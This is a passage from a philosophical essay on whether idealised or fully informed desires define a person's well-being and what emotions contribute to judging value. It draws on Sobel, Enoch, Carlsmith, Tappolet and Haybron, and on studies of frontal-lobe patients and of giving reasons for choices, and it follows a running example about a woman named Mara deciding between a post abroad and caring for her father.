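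His account also shares a difficulty with Frankfurt's. The gay man whose parents taught him to be ashamed might imagine a happy life with another man and come to want his attraction. Or his disgust might spoil what he imagines, and he would still want to be rid of the attraction. Full acquaintance would help him only if it also changed his disgust.

None of the three accounts separates reflection from emotion. Brandt excludes emotions that come from certain sources, Railton counts the person's emotions as part of the evidence, and Lewis gives emotions a role through imagination. Economists who "purify" preferences by removing errors from people's choices do something similar, but they usually say less about feelings.

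### Mara's two advisers

Brandt's test assumes that facts, presented vividly enough, have one definite effect on a person's desires. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that how they represent them affects what they want. Mara could learn that her father will probably live to eighty-one, or that he has about four winters left. She could see a chart of his declining lung function or a film of him climbing the stairs. All of these could be accurate, and requiring more vividness doesn't determine which she should see, since a film of Mara at work in the field could be just as vivid.

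If no single description of the options is the right one, perhaps the adviser should have them all. It might be better still for her to live through both options in imagination and remember everything, but then the order may matter.

Suppose the informed version of Mara begins abroad. She spends three years mapping aquifers for towns that need the maps, and gets used to making decisions that people act on. Then she lives the three years at home, with the queue at the pharmacy, her father's jokes and the long afternoons when he is asleep. She is glad to be with him, but she knows what she could be doing instead, and by the second winter she is restless, so she advises Mara to go.

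Now suppose the fully informed version of Mara experiences the life at home first. She is there when her father falls in the kitchen, and when he tells her something about her mother that he has never told anyone. Then she experiences the life abroad. The work is as good as before, but she thinks of her father's fall whenever the phone rings, and she knows which conversation she is missing, so she advises Mara to stay.

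Both advisers have the same information, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree because they lived the two lives in different orders, and the first life changed the person who lived the second. They might still agree on a good deal, such as that Mara should ask for a shorter contract and that the airport is a silly thing to worry about. But anyone who defines Mara's good as what *the* informed Mara would want has to explain which adviser that is.

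Sobel discussed a possible remedy in an earlier paper, from 1994, which was more critical of idealising accounts. The adviser could forget each life before experiencing the next, then recover all the memories at the end. This would stop the first life from affecting her experience of the second, but it wouldn't tell us how she would weigh the two once she remembered both. She would need some character to weigh them, and the result may depend on whether she is more like the woman who came back from abroad or the one who stayed at home.

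Full information also requires that one person could know what all the relevant lives are like, which Sobel and Connie Rosati both doubted. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has to sample every possible first kiss can't experience the later ones as someone who had never kissed anybody would. Similarly, an adviser who has already sat through the death of Mara's father can't easily recover what it is like for Mara not to know whether this Christmas will be his last. Reading an accurate report of that uncertainty wouldn't replace feeling it.

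Rosati's 1995 version of the objection concerns character. People understand their experiences from a point of view that depends on their traits. To know what a posting abroad is like for a shy person and for a sociable one, the adviser has to see it as each of them does. An adviser who could take up every such point of view might have no settled point of view of her own from which to prefer anything.

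These objections are strongest against accounts in which the adviser surveys every life a person could lead. Mara has two main options, and an adviser who knew both fairly well would be much better informed than she is. A defender could settle for that, as people do when they ask a friend who once made a similar move. But then the account would no longer describe a perfect standard, and both of Mara's advisers could qualify as knowing her options fairly well.

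### An adviser who looks down on her

Railton's account must also assume that what the informed self wants for the actual self reflects concern for her. Sobel raised the worry in 1994 that it might not. Many people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Mara's informed self, having known far richer lives, might feel the same about becoming Mara again, and want Mara's life to end for reasons unrelated to how it is going. The informed self might also despise Mara's ambitions, as some adults despise what they cared about at fifteen, and advise her carelessly.

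Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for Mara, and the account was supposed to explain what that is. Stripping the adviser of emotion would remove her pity and contempt, but it might also remove her concern for Mara. It would be better to ask her only to compare the options that Mara actually has. She could think two lives are both small and still see that one suits Mara better. Even so, she would need some sympathy with what Mara cares about, or she might compare the options by standards that matter only to someone like herself.

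Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, reports a general form of this complaint, that a person's idealised counterpart might be so different from her that its preferences are no reliable guide to her good. Raibley also cites Rosati's requirement that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. If the informed Mara wanted her to take up a kind of music that the actual Mara could only ever hear as noise, the advice would fail this requirement.

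Murphy defends a simpler kind of theory, based on the desires people actually have. Raibley gives reasons not to rely on actual desires alone. A diner annoyed with a slow waiter may, at that moment, want ketchup more intensely than anything else. Drivers in a rage want very badly to take revenge on other drivers. If the intensity of a desire determines how good it is to satisfy it, these people benefit enormously from ketchup and revenge. Raibley instead bases well-being on a person's values, which is close to Watson's way of deciding which side represents her.

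### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

A theory of well-being is subjective if it says that a person's own attitudes make things good for her. David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* argues that people who hold such a theory have no good reason to idealise those attitudes, for example by asking what she would want if she were fully informed. We change a watch's battery so that it tracks the time more accurately, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why they should need correcting. And if we correct them so that they track her good more accurately, her good must be independent of them.

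Enoch allowed, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires give the right answers about what is good for people, but he thought this was not enough. A theorist who starts from actual desires and adds conditions until the answers look right, he argued, is only patching the theory. He also rejected a defence based on the fact that people ordinarily try to imagine their options more fully before deciding, arguing that they do so because they assume there is a truth about value to discover. He conceded that his objection doesn't apply to someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel replied that many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, were proposing such a revision, so the concession is a large one.

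Sobel's main reply is that idealising does track independent facts, but they are facts about what the options would be like. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. In a sense, she doesn't want the marriage she would actually get. Correcting her picture helps ensure that she wants the option as it really is, and a subjectivist can value that without supposing that the marriage is good or bad independently of what she wants.

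He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can justify each precaution without a view on which flavour she should prefer, and they could run the test without knowing which flavour was which.

He also rejects the idea that only desires a person already has can connect her to her good. If someone has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it, it already suits her. Visitors to a town ask residents where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse the residents' advice because the desires it produced would be alien.

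Most subjectivists could accept this reply, and it answers Enoch's claim that they have no reason of their own to idealise.

 

The comparison with ice cream is limited because some experiences change the person who goes on to the next option. A sip of water clears the taste of vanilla, but nothing similar removes the effects of living through a father's death. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, but grants that his paper doesn't answer the objections about forecasting.

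His reply also justifies less than many idealisers want. It supports correcting Mara's picture of her options, but not making her calm or discounting what she feels once the picture is accurate. Like Hume's test, it discounts only dread that rests on a mistake. Any dread of leaving that remains is as much a response to the facts as her ambition for the job is.

Dale Dorsey idealises a different attitude. He argues that subjectivism does require idealising, though not in the way most subjectivists think. On his view, as Kelley (2021) describes it in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, a person values something to the extent that she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her. Kelley objects that some people believe nothing is good or bad for anyone. Dorsey's view implies that nothing could benefit or harm these people, yet a toothache is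 surely bad for them too.

### Carlsmith's argument

Even with a good reason to idealise, we still have to choose how to do it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that there may be no privileged way. He criticises the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. This had been roughly his own best guess. The view covers everything a person has reason to value, not only her own well-being, but the same difficulties apply to well-being.

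He begins with cases that make the view attractive. In one, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject that passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Betty seems to be making a mistake, but it differs from that of a man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin. He already wants gin, and if he knew the facts he would see that he has picked the wrong drink. Learning where her passion came from doesn't show Betty that the cause is worthless, and another woman might learn the same thing about herself, laugh, and carry on. The procedure can count Betty's passion as an error only if it gives more weight to her reaction to the passion's origin than to the passion itself.

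Carlsmith assumes that a person's values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together. If he is right, Betty has no separate set of true values in her mind that we could hold fixed while giving her more information. The procedure is supposed to turn the tangle into definite values. On this view, her values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't check it by asking whether it preserved them.

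Carlsmith asks what a fully informed person would be like. No human brain could hold all the facts, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing among microscopic mirrors. He says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. The ordinary Joe could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have turned into an alien who started out as Joe.

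A more ordinary case raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns it would do the same to her. She would now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. The facts in the novel don't settle whether becoming fully informed includes reading it, so someone has to decide.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. One is to pick it without consulting the person's attitudes, and full information is the most promising candidate. It removes mistakes like the one about the petrol. But if facts can't determine what Mara should want for its own sake, more facts won't determine how she should weigh her work against her father. The result may also be indeterminate, because it may depend on the order in which she learns things, as it did for her two advisers. Further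 conditions, such as empathy or calm, might narrow the results, but they need their own defence. Carlsmith asks why we should trust our calm judgments over our heated ones if there is no independent truth about value for calm to reveal.

We could instead use whatever procedure the person actually favours. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" appeals partly to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Mara may have no settled view about how to reflect. On some days she trusts her lists, and on others she thinks that anyone who needs a list to decide about her father has already made a mistake. Even if she had a settled view, it would be one attitude among many, and we would need a reason to judge the rest by it. Watson raised the same objection to second-order desires. And if her preferred procedure can't be wrong, she has no way to reject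 it when it implies that she should give up something she loves.

The last option is to use the procedure she would favour if idealised. This is circular, like using the best voting system to count a vote on which voting system is best. Carlsmith considers accepting any procedure that she would endorse after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass. A cult might change a recruit's values so thoroughly that he endorses everything the cult did to change them.

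One objection to this view is that it leaves people passive if they follow it to the end. Suppose Mara accepts that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. The view now tells her to do whatever she would do in her present situation. She has to decide in order to find out what that is, but she was waiting for the answer before deciding. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to make a choice that creates a standard, because she has no further self to consult.

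Carlsmith illustrates this with a friend who was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

### What is left of the idealised adviser

Carlsmith thinks two modest claims still hold. A person can be mistaken about how to get what she already values, and she can choose to defer, to different degrees, to various processes and imagined advisers. He often does this himself. For example, he imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere and see the lives of strangers as clearly as his own, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He has less reason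 to defer to imagined advisers as they become stranger.

One reply to the charge of indeterminacy is that different procedures might converge, so that the order and details make little difference. Carlsmith grants that they might, and that a standard can be vague and still useful, as the word "bald" is. None of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend his life eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. This reply is strongest when a person is about to do something that almost any informed version of her would regret. It helps Mara less, because both her options are reasonable.

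Another reply, from a reader in the discussion of the essay, is to idealise in small steps. The person must already be able to see each step as an improvement, and her slightly better-informed self then chooses the next. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reasonable way to decide whom to defer to. It avoids galaxy Joe, at least at the beginning, because nobody has to trust an adviser she can't understand. The reader accepted that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that different steps could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

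Carlsmith's idea that choice creates a standard faces a problem when applied to well-being. He describes such choices as in a sense infallible, and says he has no worked-out account of what makes them more than arbitrary. But people sometimes choose wholeheartedly, with accurate information, and still seem to choose badly for themselves. If Mara's choice made going good for her, neither three miserable years nor her later regret could show that she was wrong, unless she had also misjudged how to get something else she wanted. It is easier to believe that her choice settles the matter when the alternatives are close, or when nothing else could rank them.

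Small steps would at least give Mara something to do. Before signing anything, she could spend two weeks at the agency's field office and two weeks at her father's house, helping him with his pills and appointments. She would know more about both lives by the end of the month, though she would still have to decide which to try first.

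## What emotions contribute to judging what is good

If Mara spends two weeks at the field office and two weeks at her father's house, she will learn facts about both and also have feelings about them. The first day at the wells may thrill her, and an evening at her father's kitchen table may make her want to cancel everything. What she can learn from these feelings depends partly on what emotions are.

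### Emotions as perceptions of value

People sometimes treat emotions as mistaken, as when they tell a child there is no need to be afraid of a harmless dog. An emotion couldn't be mistaken if it were only a bodily feeling, like a shiver, or only an urge to act. Rossi and Tappolet, in *Emotions and Wellbeing*, take this as a reason to think that an emotion represents its object as having a certain value. Fear of a dog represents the dog as fearsome, and the fear is appropriate if the dog is fearsome.

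Martha Nussbaum thinks emotions contribute to judging what is good because they are themselves judgements. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she describes an emotion as the judgement that something outside a person is important for her own well-being. On this view, Mara's dread is the judgement that leaving threatens something she needs to live well.

The perceptual theory, which Christine Tappolet has done much to develop, compares emotions to sight instead. Seeing a blue mountain makes someone aware of its colour, and in favourable conditions fear makes her aware that something is fearsome. She doesn't need the concept of danger to feel afraid, which helps to explain how babies and animals can. The theory also implies that a judgement based on an emotion, like one based on sight, starts out with some justification, although further evidence can defeat it. If the theory is right, an adviser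 who tells Mara to ignore her feelings is telling her to disregard evidence.

Mara's dread may not be evidence about *her* good, however. Rossi and Tappolet reject the idea that emotions are always about the well-being of the person who has them. Someone who is afraid for a friend normally wants the friend to be safe, and not only for her own peace of mind. Even if fear evolved because it was useful, that doesn't show it is always about one's own well-being, because natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, which may include a readiness to sacrifice oneself for one's children. Mara's dread could therefore accurately reflect how her leaving would affect her father and still be a poor guide to how it would affect her.

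### Fear that survives the evidence

Some people are afraid of flying even though they sincerely believe that it is safe. In a 2003 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called such emotions recalcitrant, and argued that they are a problem for anyone who identifies emotions with judgements. If fear includes the judgement that flying is dangerous, the nervous passenger believes that flying is both dangerous and safe, and he doesn't seem that confused. If we say instead that he only thinks of the plane as dangerous, without believing it, it is hard to explain what is wrong with his fear. People who read novels also entertain thoughts they don't believe, and they aren't irrational for doing so.

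Nussbaum can reply that people often hold contradictory beliefs, especially when they acquired one of them in childhood. The perceptual theory has an easier answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. The passenger's fear might persist for a similar reason, without his holding contradictory beliefs.

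The philosopher Bennett Helm pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, but the passenger's fear does seem at least mildly irrational. Tappolet replies that we can train our emotions in a way that we can't train our eyes. People take courses to overcome a fear of flying, so someone with a misleading fear could work on it. Michael Brady has suggested that the fault lies in how the fear affects the passenger's attention. It keeps him listening to the engines long after he has settled whether they are safe.

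Mara's dread may not be recalcitrant. She has concluded that taking the post is the better option overall, and her dread presents leaving her father as a loss. Both can be correct, because the better option can still involve losing something important. Her dread would conflict with her conclusion only if it presented going as a mistake. People who say that someone's feelings contradict her considered judgement often mistake a feeling about one part of a choice for a verdict on the whole.

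### Whether an emotion can be a reason

Brady's main objection to the perceptual theory, in his book *Emotional Insight* (2013), is that emotions don't support judgements in the way perceptions do. If someone asks why you believe there is a dog in the garden, you can answer that you see it. If she asks why you think the dog is dangerous, it is much less satisfactory to answer that you are afraid of it. She will want to hear about its teeth or its attack on the postman, because fear needs a reason in a way that sight does not. Once you have noticed the teeth, they support both the fear and the judgement, so the fear adds nothing to the case.

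Brady allows that an emotion can substitute for reasons that a person hasn't found yet. This role is more modest than the emotion's role in the perceptual theory, because the emotion no longer supports the judgment once the person finds those reasons.

A defender of the theory can reply that people often don't find the reasons. Rossi and Tappolet quote Karen Jones's suggestion that a person's emotions can track her reasons when her all-things-considered judgement does not. This was true of Arpaly's chemistry student, Emily, whose restlessness responded to real faults in her programme that she never identified. Something that needs reasons can also supply them. A doctor's belief that a patient has pneumonia needs support from an X-ray, but it still gives the patient's family a reason to cancel a holiday. If an experienced nurse feels uneasy about a patient, a sensible doctor will check on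 the patient, even if neither can say what is wrong.

The nurse's unease deserves attention because nurses have been right before. This suggests that the perceptual theory should count an emotion as good evidence only if the person's emotions of that kind have been fairly reliable about that subject. Mara may be excellent at sensing when her father is hiding something but terrible at predicting how she will feel about a move, since people often mispredict their feelings.

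Brady argues that emotions contribute by directing attention. Fear or guilt keeps a person's mind on something and makes her look for reasons for or against her initial reaction. She may then understand what is at stake better than someone who was simply given the right answer. In Mara's case, her dread might have made her ask her brother exactly when he is moving in. On this account, her feelings strongly influence her reflection but have no separate authority after it. However, this works only if she finds an explanation for them. If she still can't explain the dread after weeks, Brady's view implies that she should give it little weight, whereas Emily's case suggests that she may just not have found the explanation.

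### Dread as a sign of conflicting commitments

So far, the dread has been either a response to the facts or a mistake about them. *Emotional Self-Dissonance* (Ratcliffe, 2026) describes emotions that instead reveal a tension among the things a person already cares about.

Ratcliffe starts from Helm's distinction between the target of an emotion and its focus. When someone fears a hungry tiger, the tiger is the target and her survival is the focus. The fear is intelligible because her survival matters to her. A person's projects, relationships, habits and commitments together form what Ratcliffe calls her evaluative orientation, the background against which things matter to her. She rarely notices this background, and it is never wholly consistent, because its parts developed at different times and belong to different areas of her life.

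A person who gets a promotion may feel proud and also guilty about having put her job before her family. Ratcliffe thinks this differs from feeling proud and separately judging that she has neglected her children, because the guilt makes the pride itself hesitant. He has occasionally given an academic talk with one of his children in the front row, and a performance that would normally feel natural then felt slightly insincere. It felt that way because two contexts he usually kept apart had met, not because he had discovered that he was a fraud or that the father was the real Ratcliffe and the professor an act.

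A purely recalcitrant emotion would clash with everything a person cares about, but many emotions clash with some of her commitments and fit others. Mara's dread, for example, clashes with her professional plans but fits her attachment to her father. If she calls the dread irrational because it conflicts with her reflective goal, she assumes that the goal accounts for everything she cares about, when it may account for only the part she considered.

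Ratcliffe argues from examples and descriptions of experience, and he accepts that people may often misinterpret their own emotions. The tension Mara feels is also weak evidence that she is about to choose badly. Ratcliffe doubts that anyone could or should make a whole life consistent, and people mostly put up with conflicts until they cause practical trouble. If Mara stayed at home, she might feel the same tension every time a colleague wrote to her from abroad. She can tell from her dread that both commitments still matter to her, but not which one to favour.

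### Emotional condition as part of well-being

Emotions may matter to Mara's well-being even if they are useless as evidence about it. A passenger who spends ten hours terrified in a safe plane is wrong about the danger but still has a horrible flight. Rossi and Tappolet distinguish the claim that emotions inform us about well-being from the claim that they are part of it. Whether they are part of it depends on the theory of well-being. A theory based on informed preferences includes them only if the person has preferences about them, and a fully informed person might want to be rid of all her emotions. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes being able to love, to grieve and to feel justified anger. Since grief is miserable, her reason for including it can't be that it is pleasant.

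Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, gives emotional condition a much larger role. He understands happiness as a broadly positive emotional state, which includes a person's moods, how absorbed she is in what she does, and whether she feels at ease or constantly on guard. He argues that well-being consists partly in fulfilling one's own nature, which includes a characteristic way of responding emotionally. According to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, this nature belongs to the individual and not to human beings in general. For example, some people flourish in a noisy trading room that would overwhelm others.

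Haybron's best-known case against giving authority to values is a lawyer named Claudia. Her job gives her plenty of wealth and social status, which she cares about more than happiness, but it also leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, and would regard either as worthwhile, but she wouldn't accept an average income and social position for any amount of happiness. Haybron stipulates that she reasons correctly, knows all the relevant facts and would not change her mind however long she thought about it.

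Claudia therefore meets every condition of the idealising accounts. A fully informed Claudia would advise her actual self to stay at the firm. If she would still be better off in a classroom, then neither her values nor her idealised preferences settle what is good for her.

The argument depends on that "if". Someone could insist that Claudia has given up happiness for something that matters more to her, and that nobody else can say she gave up too much. This seems most plausible if we imagine, as Haybron permits, that she cares about competing and winning, and not just about the money. But part of the reluctance to judge her choice may come from a worry about interference. We can believe that Claudia would be better off as a teacher and also believe that nobody should make her become one. Once we set that worry aside, it is hard to look at years of anxiety and depression and conclude that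 they were bad for her only to the extent that she thinks they were.

Haybron suggests that two broad approaches to well-being differ on whether the self that "reflects, deliberates and judges enjoys a special authority". He thinks it doesn't, although he expects good reflection to lead most people to the right values.

One difficulty for Haybron's view is how to identify someone's emotional nature. He accepts that people can change it, for example by learning to explain setbacks more optimistically. Suppose Claudia takes a course in this and becomes cheerful at the firm. She might have fulfilled her nature, or she might have replaced it with a more convenient one. Haybron holds that happiness fulfills the self only if it is authentic, but we would still need a way to tell which of the two had happened.

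### How values-based theories answer Claudia's case

Raibley and Valerie Tiberius both base well-being on values, so Claudia is a problem for them. Both think that values involve emotion. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) says that valuing something partly means desiring, loving or enjoying it over a long period, seeing that attitude as representing who one is, and letting it shape one's feelings and plans.

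He recognises that even values of this kind can go wrong, and discusses an example that Arpaly borrowed from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A woman wants a piece of cake, steps back to consider the desire on its merits, decides that the cake isn't worth the calories and walks away feeling dignified. Korsgaard meant this to illustrate reflection. Arpaly observed that it could equally be the inner monologue of a woman with severe anorexia who weighs less than eighty-five pounds. This woman feels that she is calmly choosing among her desires, but a fear she isn't aware of determines her choice. Feeling calm and in control is therefore poor evidence that one's reflection is separate from one's emotions.

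Raibley first replies that a person fares well only if she is also stably disposed to keep realising her values, which requires physical and emotional health. The woman with anorexia is destroying the health on which everything else she values depends. For Claudia, he adds that a well-functioning agent adjusts her values in response to evidence, including evidence about her own feelings. Claudia has not done this, despite years of stress.

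But Raibley admits that this may not be enough. Claudia may manage her anxiety so that it doesn't interfere with her work, and her values may respond very well to everything else, such as changes in the market for lawyers. The theory would then imply that she is doing well, which he finds unacceptable. So he adds that it is bad in itself for a person when her conscious values conflict with drives and emotional dispositions she can't easily change. He argues that values matter because they let people plan and act over long periods, and that people also need their drives and feelings in order to act. He concludes that values are usually, but not always, authoritative about what benefits a person.

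This considerable concession gives Haybron the verdict he wanted about Claudia and limits the authority of reflective goals from within a theory designed to respect them. It is less useful to someone in Mara's position. Raibley's addition implies that a person should revise a value that clashes with a fixed part of her emotional nature, but Mara's love of her work may be as fixed as her love of her father. If so, she will have some inner conflict whichever she chooses.

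Tiberius builds a similar condition into her theory from the start. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she argues that a life goes well to the extent that a person pursues and fulfils values that suit her emotionally, that she can realise together, and that she sees as making her life go well. Claudia's values do not suit her emotionally. Fabian, in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, connects Tiberius's idea of suitability with psychological theories of the self. Tiberius also gives the example of Bob, who cares most about his work and his family. She argues that he would probably fulfil more of what he values by doing moderately well at both than by giving up either. A one-year post with regular visits home might likewise let Mara fulfil more of what she values.

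A reviewer of *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, Tiberius's later book, asks why emotional suitability matters. It could matter because feelings help people keep pursuing their values. In that case, a strong-willed ascetic who suppresses her unruly feelings and lives by her principles would be doing well, and her inner struggle would not in itself make her worse off. Or it could matter because feelings are the source of a person's values and show her what she cares about. Then her well-being seems to come from fulfilling her emotional nature, as Haybron thinks.

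The reviewer's other case is a person so depressed that she finds no value in anything. Tiberius agrees that this person's life goes badly. But someone with no values can't fail to fulfil them, so it is hard to see what in Tiberius's theory makes her life bad. On Haybron's theory, her life goes badly because she needs to care about something and doesn't. This case seems to be the strongest evidence that emotional condition matters to well-being independently of a person's values. Anyone who accepts that can still hold that values matter too, and that an ambitious person may reasonably accept some unhappiness.

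### Patients with damage to the frontal lobe

Both sides of this debate assume that a person could first work out what she values and then consider how she feels. Neurologists have studied people who seemed to have lost the ability to consider how they felt but could still work out what they valued. Most had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

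The most famous patient is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He is generally taken to be the patient EVR of earlier reports. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the lining of his brain, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. His intelligence and memory remained good, but he could spend an afternoon at work deciding how to sort a set of documents, and he lost his job. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes a description of EVR trying to choose a restaurant. He would discuss each one's menu, seating plan and management for hours, drive round to see how busy they were, and still be unable to decide. He also put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's advice, and went bankrupt.

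Damasio noticed that Elliot described these disasters without distress. Elliot said that subjects which had once stirred him no longer did. In the laboratory he could list ways of dealing with a social problem and predict their consequences, but he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio proposed that people normally associate options with somatic markers, his term for bodily feelings left over from similar situations. These feelings rule out most of the options before any reasoning starts, so without them Elliot had to reason about all of them.

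Elliot's case alone can't establish that the damage to his emotions impaired his decisions, because the operation may have damaged his emotions and his decision-making separately.

Damasio and his colleagues devised a gambling task in which a player takes cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but impose even larger losses, and the other two pay less but produce a net gain. In a 1997 study, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients. The healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to take a card from a bad deck, even before they could say which decks were bad, but the patients didn't. Three of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, so they seem to have known what was good without being moved by it.

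Critics have offered other explanations. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so the feelings may have come after the knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out in 2005 that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they reordered the cards to remove the early run of wins, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Messimeris and colleagues report that damage elsewhere in the brain also causes poor results on the task. They also find consistent evidence that ventromedial patients have trouble reversing what they have learned, which is a different problem from having no feelings to guide them.

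### Choices that vary but still form an order

Researchers then turned to simpler choices, such as which of two foods someone prefers. Several studies found that ventromedial patients were more likely to choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Someone who really had such preferences could lose money indefinitely. If she preferred a concert by Adele to one by Beyoncé, Beyoncé to Celine Dion, and Celine Dion to Adele, a ticket seller could keep exchanging her ticket for one she preferred and charge a small fee each time. Economists call preferences transitive if they contain no such circles.

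But choices can also form a circle because someone changed her mind between questions. To distinguish the two causes, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, one set of five items gave ten possible pairs, and each pair came up 15 times.

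Repeating the choices allowed a test of whether each one could have come from some complete ranking, even one that changed from moment to moment. Suppose a man picks the first of three paintings over the second 90% of the time, and the second over the third 90% of the time. At most 10% of his rankings put the second above the first, and at most 10% put the third above the second. At least 80% therefore put all three in order, so he should pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time. In general, the probability of choosing A over C must be at least the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus one. The test is demanding because only about 5% of the possible patterns of choice among five items pass it.

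None of the 39 tests on the ventromedial patients (13 people, each tested in three categories) showed a significant violation. Five of the 60 tests on healthy people did, as did one of the 30 tests on the other frontal patients.

The ventromedial patients' choices varied more than healthy people's. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for one option builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The noise averaged 0.12 in the ventromedial patients, 0.09 in the healthy group and 0.07 in the other frontal patients. The difference between the ventromedial and healthy groups only just reached statistical significance. The earlier findings also held in a second set of items, in which each pair came up once. Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, made up 9.93% of the possible cases for the ventromedial patients, compared with 5.71%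 for healthy people. However, the figure for the other frontal patients was 9.09%, so choosing in circles may not be specific to ventromedial damage.

Yu and colleagues conclude that this part of the brain helps to make preferences strong and stable, but that people can choose rationally without it. This bears on the idea that reflection needs emotion, because a patient whose rankings of artworks are internally consistent but keep changing meets a minimal standard of rationality and might still be unable to hold a reflective goal for three years. Extending the finding from artworks to careers is speculative, though, and the researchers chose items as close in value as possible, which makes anyone more likely to waver.

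A more basic reason not to treat these patients as people who reason without emotion is that they still have emotions. Messimeris and colleagues describe gambling studies in which patients with ventromedial damage rated their wins as pleasant and had normal bodily responses. A large study of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries found no greater loss of pleasure in those with ventromedial damage on both sides, although an earlier study had found less happiness. The damage also affects abilities that aren't obviously emotional, such as updating what one has learned. Lesions differ in size and position, and the groups are small. Most of these patients also decide quite readily in experiments, unlike EVR when choosing a restaurant.

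People with damage to a brain region that many researchers link to emotion retain some ability to choose coherently, but they don't become the pure and efficient reasoners we would expect if feelings only interfered with reasoning. Nobody has yet tested a person who reflects with no emotion at all, and such a person probably doesn't exist.

### Giving reasons for a choice

Psychologists have also tested what happens when healthy people reflect more than usual. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed with the experts fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

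An expert's ranking is a doubtful guide to which jam a student should like. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues used a better measure, the students' own later satisfaction. Women at an American university chose a poster to take home, either an art print, such as a Monet or Van Gogh, or a humorous picture of an animal. About one in twenty of those who just chose took a humorous poster, compared with about a third of those who first explained their likes and dislikes. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than those who had not.

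Wilson's explanation is that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words. They can easily say what is funny about a kitten but struggle to say what is good about water lilies. They then adopt the opinion their reasons support, but their original feeling returns over the following weeks. If this is right, Mara's lists may give too much weight to salary and job title and too little to what it is like to sit with her father in silence.

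These results come from small samples, and people who know a lot about a subject seem less prone to the effect, presumably because they have words for what they like. A 2015 study by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested a related but more ambitious claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after thinking. It found no such advantage among 399 participants, and the team's review of earlier work suggested that the positive results had come mainly from small samples. This doesn't refute the poster study, which tested something else, but it is a reason for caution. Explaining a choice for a few minutes at a psychologist's request is also quite different from thinking about one's life for several weeks.

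Other experiments suggest that people can give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter if we include those who later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

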